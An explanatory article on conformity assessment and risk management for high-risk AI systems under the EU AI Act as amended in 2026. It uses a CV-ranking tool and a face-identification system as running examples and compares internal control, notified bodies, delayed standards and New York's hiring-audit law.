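# Conformity assessment and logging for high-risk AI systems, and whether a model's architecture can be audited

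## What is a conformity assessment, and which AI systems need one?

A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells it or puts it to use. European Union law has long required one from the makers of toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, extends the procedure to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, identifies people by their faces or guides a surgical robot.

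Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines conformity assessment more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. This definition is taken from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The assessment does not cover whether the system is useful, worth its price, or better than the person it replaces.

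### The product-safety model

Conformity assessment is part of an approach to regulating goods that the EU has used since the 1980s. Legislators set general requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a small child. Standards bodies, chiefly the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, then work out the technical details, such as how small a detachable part may be and how to measure it. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, cites such a standard in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show in some other way that the product meets those requirements.

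The next step is the assessment, which the manufacturer carries out alone for many products. For riskier ones, the law requires a notified body to take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work. If the product meets the requirements, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and officials may not have examined the product before it goes on sale. Market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale and can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw them.

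The AI Act adopts all of these steps, but they don't fit AI systems perfectly. An inspector can test whether a lift's brake holds its rated load, and the brake changes little in a year, whereas an AI system can change after release. The Act also protects fundamental rights, and nobody has an equivalent of the load test for discrimination. According to the European Commission's introductory page on the law, *AI Act*, one reason for legislating is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone unfairly lost a job or a public benefit. An assessor checking whether a system meets the requirements faces the same difficulty.

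### Providers and deployers, and two examples

The Act places most duties on the provider. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they sell there, or if people in the EU use what their systems produce. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

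Two invented systems serve as examples here. The first is a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. A small software firm built it on a general-purpose AI model, a model able to do many kinds of task, which it rents from a large laboratory. The firm sells the tool to employers, so the firm is the provider and the employers are deployers. An employer that built such a tool for its own hiring would be both. The laboratory is the provider of the model, not of the system, and the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter that doesn't require a conformity assessment or a CE mark. The tool handles 50,000 applications a year, so a fault that misplaces one applicant in a hundred would affect 500 people a year, few of whom would have any way of noticing.

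The second system identifies faces by comparing people in recorded camera footage with a reference database and returning likely matches. Its maker sells it to organisations that have a legal basis for using it. Among the Act's listed uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body to do the assessment, so the face-identification system may need one, while the CV tool's provider does the assessment itself.

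### Two routes into the high-risk class

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it. In the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, this is the next step after establishing that the software is an AI system. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes uses described in promotional material and sales statements, as well as in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, so a provider that advertises a use in its brochure gains little by disclaiming it in the manual.

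Some AI systems are high-risk because of existing product law. Annex I of the Act lists laws on products such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 of them. Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions (the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the wording before the 2026 additions). It must be a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

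Much depends on what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, narrowed the definition because legislators thought the old one risked covering too much. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems that serve only comfort, efficiency, automation or the non-safety side of quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a hand in the closing door would qualify. Software that learns the building's traffic to shorten waiting times normally would not, but its maker still has to work out what happens when it fails. The law also leaves out products that need a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety,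 such as radio interference.

For products under Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, which include aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the requirements are to be introduced through the sector's own legislation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, leaving eleven laws in Section A. The European Parliament and Council cited the risk of overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as the reason.

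Machines are not formally exempt, because the Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act. These must cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, nobody can check whether they protect workers as well as the AI Act does. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws in Section A already give protection at least as strong, so that particular duties under the AI Act can be reduced.

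The other way a system can be high-risk is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The system's intended purpose has to match one of the listed uses, not just fall within one of the areas.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples, puts a tool that ranks candidates for an employer on the high-risk list, but not one that ranks vacancies for a candidate, since the candidate starts it and the employer has no control over it. An assistant that answers new employees' questions also falls outside the recruitment heading, although it may come under another heading if it feeds into performance reviews.

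For face identification the relevant entry is point 1(a), which Statewatch's *Annex I*, an extract published by a civil liberties organisation, reproduces. It covers remote biometric identification: recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a database. It leaves out verification, where the sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the traveller's own passport is therefore not on this list, and the system in the example is. (Police use of such identification in real time in public places is a separate matter, which the Act prohibits with narrow exceptions.)

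### The exemption that a provider claims for itself

Annex III casts a wide net, and Article 6(3) lets some systems out again. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must also hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
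- It improves the result of something a human has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or sway the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

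In the European Commission's draft examples for recruitment, software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register is exempt because it returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Software that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database that recruiters can search is also exempt. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision.

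The boundary is less clear than the examples suggest. The European Commission also classes as high-risk a tool that searches a CV database by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. Perhaps one added feature separates this tool from the exempt searchable database. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also give the wrong ground for exempting the database, because they describe a narrow procedural task but cite the condition for preparatory work. The Commission issued the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline Article 6 set for the finished guidelines.

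The CV tool in the running example fails the test for two reasons. It materially influences who gets an interview, and it profiles people by evaluating their fitness for work. The face-identification system would probably not meet any of the four conditions, because its users act on the match it returns.

Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, documents its reasoning before release, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the documentation to a national authority on request. Providers have an obvious incentive to claim the exemption, since it frees them from the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 amendment, would have dropped the duty to register exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty and only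 shortened the form, on the ground that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Keeping it was the better choice, because without the register an authority would have no list of the providers that had exempted themselves and could hardly know whose documentation to request.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The requirements at the centre of the assessment take up seven articles:

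- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, estimates and reduces risks throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data governance:** the provider uses training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and examines them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider keeps a file that demonstrates compliance to authorities and notified bodies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system automatically logs events while it runs.
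- **Article 13, transparency:** the deployer receives the information it needs to interpret the output and use the system properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people can supervise the system, and override or stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system reaches an appropriate level of each and holds it.

These articles set no measurable thresholds. The Act has no maximum error rate for a CV tool or minimum hit rate for face identification, and its wording is rarely more exact than "appropriate". This is normal in the product-safety model, because the standards supply the measurable requirements. But when the standards are late, providers don't know what they must do to comply.

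### When the rules apply, and why the dates moved

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, because the 2026 amendment postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not mention Section 5, which contains the assessment procedure. On a literal reading, the procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the requirements it is used to check do not apply yet.

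The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment framework that the law relies on. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026.

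In November 2025, the Commission had instead proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council dropped the link and made those two dates the only ones. Fixed dates are easier to plan around and remove any advantage in delaying the standards, but they also prevent the rules from starting sooner if the standards are ready early. Under either version, the standards could still be unfinished in December 2027. The legislators responded to this risk by telling the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time.

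The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started to apply. Parliament had settled its position on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The signed text is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. These dates come from the Regulation, but the research service's timeline puts the adoption on 29 May, which cannot be right if Parliament voted in June.

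The European Commission estimated that its whole package of simplifications, including the delay, would save businesses, administrations and the public between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Under the law as adopted, listed uses will go sixteen more months without a mandatory assessment, and in that time the CV tool would rank about 67,000 applications. Data protection and equality law still cover those applicants, but mainly by letting them complain or sue afterwards, and rejected applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain. Most systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

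### Comparable laws elsewhere

Of three other jurisdictions with broad AI laws, Vietnam comes closest to the European model. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 to take effect in March 2026, requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems and requires providers to keep technical documentation and operating logs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires no comparable assessment before sale. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of the measures they take, but certification is voluntary. Colorado's 2024 AI law focused on organizations that use AI. It originally required these deployers to carry out impact assessments of systems that weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and to keep the records, but it required no certificate or mark.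 Colorado's legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to revisit the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect employers' current obligations.

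## How is the assessment carried out, and by whom?

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own systems. Outside assessors take part only for some biometric systems and for many regulated products. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which procedure applies, and a provider can work through it like this:

1. If a product law in Section A of Annex I covers the system, the provider follows that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. It does so even if the system also matches a use listed in Annex III.
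2. If the system is in Annex III under any heading except biometrics, the provider uses internal control, which Annex VI describes.
3. If the system is biometric and the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full, the provider may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, which Annex VII describes.
4. If the system is biometric and the provider has not applied them in full, a notified body must assess it.

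Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission writes when the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable standards. The biometric heading covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and systems that categorise people by their physical features. Under the original wording of *Article 43*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the biometric system.

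As of December 2026, no biometric provider can meet the condition for a free choice. The only standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act covers the provider's internal procedures, not a system's accuracy or logs. The maker of the face-identification system would therefore need a notified body if it applied today. The CV tool's provider assesses its own tool whether or not standards exist. Without them, it has to decide both what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether the tool has reached it.

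### Regulated products

A company that puts high-risk AI into a medical device goes through the medical-device procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The European Parliament and Council amended this part of Article 43 in July 2026. The assessor must now also examine the company's quality management system under Article 17, and the company can include the AI Act's procedures in those it already keeps under product law. Guides that predate the amendment, such as *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* by Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), are based on the older wording.

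Some product laws, including toy law, let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the maker of a toy containing high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Under another new sentence, manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure merely because their product contains high-risk AI. The recitals suggest that this sentence doesn't remove the condition, although it could be read that way, because they describe manufacturers as relying on harmonised standards for both the product law and the AI Act. Manufacturers therefore can't use the option until the missing AI standards are available.

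### Internal control: the CV tool

Annex VI has three steps, and the small firm behind the CV tool could complete all of them without leaving its office.

The provider starts by checking its own quality management system against Article 17, which lists thirteen things that the written procedures must cover, from test methods and data management to the reporting of serious incidents and staff responsibilities. The amended law scales these duties to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked enterprises may also meet parts of the list in a simplified way, following guidelines that the Commission must write.

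Next, the firm judges from its technical documentation whether the tool meets the requirements. The documentation describes how the firm built the tool and on what data, how it tested the tool, which risks it found, which standards it applied and how people supervise the tool. Suppose the firm tests the tool on 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters once ranked, and 85% of the applicants the tool puts in the top tenth were also in the recruiters' top tenth. The firm chose the test set and the measure, and it chose to treat the recruiters' rankings as correct, although the recruiters may have been biased. It also decides whether 85% is good enough. The Act requires the firm to document all this but sets no minimum figure.

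The laboratory that supplies the general-purpose model holds some of the evidence, because the firm can't describe training data it has never seen. Article 25 requires a supplier and a provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this duty. A firm with a dozen employees may still find it hard to get much information or help from a large laboratory.

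In the last step of Annex VI, the firm checks that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. The annex doesn't require the firm to have anyone other than the developers do the checking, or to send the results to anybody.

The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. Before release, it registers itself and the tool in the EU database. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, includes the original text of these duties in Articles 47 to 49. The firm must keep the declaration and the documentation available for ten years to any authority that requests them.

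### Third-party assessment: the face-identification system

The maker of the face-identification system must satisfy an outside assessor, called a notified body. It submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the face-identification system's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the full procedure. The maker chooses the notified body but must declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another, which makes it harder to apply to several in search of a lenient one.

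The application for the quality management system includes the maker's procedures and the name and documentation of every AI system they govern. The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons.

Besides reading the technical documentation, the notified body can get access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them, and it can demand further evidence or tests. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed.

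If the maker tested its system on sharp photographs taken from the front but sells it for use on recorded camera footage, the notified body could require new tests on footage, including night scenes and partly hidden faces. It could also run its own tests if the results still left it in doubt. But if the maker's tests satisfy it, Annex VII does not require the notified body to run the system at all. The document it issues is therefore called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". It gives the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on the certificate's validity, and the data that identify the system.

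If a notified body finds that a system does not meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the fault is in the training data, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining could cost far more than the assessment, so the maker has good reason to settle questions about data before training.

After receiving the certificate, the provider signs the declaration, adds the CE mark with the notified body's number beside it, and registers the system. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits and may run more tests during them. The provider must give it access to the premises where the systems are designed, developed and tested, and must report planned changes that could affect compliance. Under internal control,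 no notified body audits the provider. This may be a bigger difference between the two procedures than the initial examination, because an AI system can change a good deal in four years.

### Assessments under the AI Office

The 2026 amendment added Article 75(1e), which sets out a variant of the third-party procedure for systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises in place of the national authorities. With some exceptions, these are systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

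If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. If the notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. The provider pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to take this route. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need a third-party assessment, and the law excludes most product-related AI from the AI Office's remit. A laboratory that sold emotion recognition based on its own general-purpose model would qualify, and so would a social network that built face identification into its service. The CV tool would not, because its provider rents the model from another company and assesses the tool itself.

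Having the Commission assign the assessor improves on the ordinary procedure, because the provider can no longer choose its own assessor and switch to another next time. But the AI Office would also have to investigate the system if something went wrong later, and any serious fault it found would cast doubt on a certificate that a notified body had issued in the Commission's name. The amendment contains no safeguard aimed at this conflict.

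### What the standards do, and where they stand

A system built to a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so an authority that doubts this has to show where the system falls short. A standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, on quality management systems, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but it did not take effect as a harmonised standard until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Before then, providers could use it as guidance, but following it gave them no presumption of conformity with the Act.

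| Subject | Articles | Standard | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
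| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The finished standard is probably the least helpful for judging a system. The CV tool's provider can use it to organise testing, but not to decide how to measure bias in a ranking or how much bias is too much. The standard's legal effect isn't entirely clear either. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The Commission evidently believes a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 too, because it considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could do so.

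The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the Act, because the two differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, and many companies already hold certificates for it. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A CV tool that wrongly rejected older applicants without anyone noticing might pose a great risk to those applicants but little to its maker's objectives.

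The standards missed their 2025 deadlines partly because of problems in the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that included letting small groups of experts finish the slowest drafts and allowing publication without a final formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

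EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC will have to adopt them by early September 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the rules start on 2 December. Providers would then have no time to apply them by that date. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but was not planning common specifications. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Biometric providers can use internal control only with standards or common specifications, so if they had only guidance, they would still need a notified body.

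### Who writes the standards

Private organisations write the standards that will determine, for many providers, what the Act requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who took part in the drafting or read the agendas and minutes. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work.

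The Commission pointed to its review of each finished standard and to the seven officials it has registered as observers in the drafting committee, who advise on the law but can't vote. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission holds no official figures and the membership list it can consult doesn't show whom an expert works for. A head count also doesn't show who does most of the drafting, and large companies can more easily pay for the time that drafting takes.

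The legal argument concerned a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the same interest extends to documents from the drafting process.

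Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also asked the Commission to use its means to make the drafting more transparent, and made several suggestions. These suggestions don't bind the Commission, so for now outsiders can comment on a draft during its public enquiry but can't find out who argued for which clause.

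### Is self-assessment strong enough?

Critics objected to self-assessment as soon as the Commission proposed the Act. In a 2021 joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment of high-risk systems in general. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) pointed out that even the makers of biometric systems could assess their own systems once standards existed.

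A provider that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it. Toymakers have the same interest, and the EU has let them assess their own toys for decades. This works tolerably well because many faults in toys are easy to notice. If a wheel comes off, parents complain and shops stop ordering the toy. With the CV tool, the people harmed by a fault are not the customers and seldom learn that anything went wrong, while the employer who pays for the tool may be happy with it. The provider therefore lacks much of the outside pressure that keeps toymakers honest, and the vaguely worded requirements make a generous assessment easy to defend.

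The legislators chose internal control mainly because of limited assessment capacity. According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, so the law should limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". If every provider in Annex III had to find a notified body by December 2027, many would wait a long time, and some of the assessors would know less about the system than its developers. This is a good reason to start with internal control, but it isn't evidence that internal control works, and it becomes weaker as assessors gain experience.

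Cost is a less convincing answer, at least on the official estimates. The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to develop. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000, verification another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight €5,000 to €8,000 a year for deployers. For the CV tool, which handles 50,000 applications a year, the provider's compliance and verification costs would come to between 18 and 29 cents per application in the first year.

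These figures draw on Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which the Commission ordered. The study estimated the hours of work each requirement would take and multiplied them by an hourly rate. Its total was much higher, at about €29,000 for a provider that had done none of the work before. The Commission's figure is lower partly because the Commission assumed that many providers already do some of the work. The study also estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to build from scratch, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain.

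The provider has to pay for a quality management system under either procedure, so the relevant figure for the dispute is the extra cost of the outside assessor, which the study put at roughly €17,000 to €23,000 per system. That is a real expense for a small firm, but it is small compared with the cost of the quality management system. All of these numbers are forecasts from before the final text, and nobody can measure the true costs until providers have to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendment mostly cosmetic.

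An outside assessor doesn't guarantee compliance either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality management system. In a case about the implants, the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, though it must act when it has evidence that something is wrong. The procedure in Annex VII also consists mainly of examining what the provider hands over, so a provider determined to cheat might pass it too. Outside assessment is more useful for honest providers that have overlooked something, and they are probably more common.

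### New York's experience with hiring audits

Defenders of self-assessment also argue that providers will be careful because an authority may later demand the documentation and fine them. New York City has some experience with such enforcement for hiring software. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

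For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. A missing document therefore doesn't show whether an employer uses no such tool, has interpreted the definition to exclude its tool, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance".

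The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, which misdirected three-quarters of them.

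New York's law requires independent auditors, so its failures are not evidence that self-assessment is worse than third-party assessment. They point to two other weaknesses that an outside assessor would not fix. The company alone decides whether the law applies to it, and the authority waits for complaints from people who have no way to know that they should complain. A provider under the AI Act can also decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk class, but it has to register that decision. New York has no such register, so an authority there would have to search employers' websites one by one. New York fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a provider that breaches its duties under the AI Act faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

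Large fines deter violations only if authorities check for them. Member states have been slow to set up those authorities, so the argument for relying on later policing depends on one of the least finished parts of the system. Internal control could work reasonably well for a tool like the CV ranker if the authorities inspect files at random from the start. If they wait for complaints, their findings will probably resemble the New York figures.

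Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the other Annex III uses by delegated act, without a new law. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra assessments. The power runs until August 2029 and is renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. By then, internal control will have been mandatory for only about twenty months, and its results will mostly be in the providers' own files, which the Commission will have to request if it wants to know whether the procedure works.

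## What must the risk-management system show?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to find out how their systems could harm people, reduce those risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must keep doing this while the system is in use, and document the process so that an assessor or authority can follow their reasoning. The 2026 amendment did not change the article. The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the current text.

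### The steps

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. For hiring software, it helps to look for risks at each stage of the process. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring the match with the job, making the shortlist, and the recruiter's final decision. The software might misread a CV with an unusual layout, or give a lower score for a career break, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage.

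The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, both for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might connect the CV tool to software that sends rejection letters automatically, although recruiters are instructed in the manual to read the applications. A police officer might treat a face match as proof of identity. After release, the provider also has to evaluate any new risks that post-market monitoring reveals.

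Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcome is. The firm can measure how a career break changes a score, but not, in advance, what happens to a job seeker when most employers use tools built on the same few models.

Next, the provider adopts measures in a set order:

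1. It eliminates or reduces each risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

A warning in the manual therefore can't replace a feasible design change.

The article's wording is untidy in places. The list of steps mentions measures only for risks from intended use, but the paragraph on the order of measures covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, so the measures should address misuse too. Another paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It makes more sense to read this as excluding risks outside the provider's influence, such as an employer's personal dislike of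 an applicant, because a literal reading would let a provider ignore a risk that no design can reduce, which might be the worst one.

Measures can also conflict with the Act's other requirements, and the provider has to find a balance. To check whether the CV tool treats older applicants fairly, the firm needs to know their ages, which means handling more personal data. The provider must also consider whether its system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if employers used the CV tool to select apprentices.

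Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set before testing began. Otherwise it could run many tests and report only the best result. But the article doesn't require the provider to file them with anyone, so an assessor has to rely on dated records to check whether the thresholds were set before the tests.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, which check procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. An assessor needs both to judge the risk-management system, because a provider can document a tool very well even though it fails to meet its own limits.

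### Risks to people, not to the company

Many companies already manage risk under ISO 31000, the general international standard on the subject. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the company's own objectives, so a company that follows it may insure against a risk or accept it to pursue an opportunity.

Insurance does not help a company comply with Article 9. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and one of them sues and wins €10,000. The company's risk is then €10,000 a year, which an insurer would probably cover cheaply, but Article 9 also concerns the other 999 applicants, who get nothing. The company can reuse its existing risk registers and review meetings, but it has to reassess the risks from the applicants' side.

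### What the draft standard adds

The European standard meant to support Article 9, prEN 18228, takes its approach from product safety. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has clauses on a risk-management plan, a test plan, the order of measures, and a file that holds all the records. Separate clauses cover setting criteria for each remaining risk and for the overall remaining risk, and an annex covers fundamental rights.

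The draft separates a hazard, a potential source of harm, from the hazardous situation that exposes people to it and from the harm itself. In the CV tool, the hazard might be a scoring method that marks down long careers. The hazardous situation arises when an employer uses the tool for a vacancy that older people have applied for, and the harm occurs when a qualified applicant misses the shortlist because of age. Separating the three helps the firm see where it can intervene.

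According to the longer extract in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, the draft counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no material loss and never finds out.

But the draft, like Article 9, gives no number for acceptable risk. Providers must set objective criteria, and the draft explicitly leaves the acceptable levels open. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context according to society's current values, which a software firm with a dozen employees would struggle to determine.

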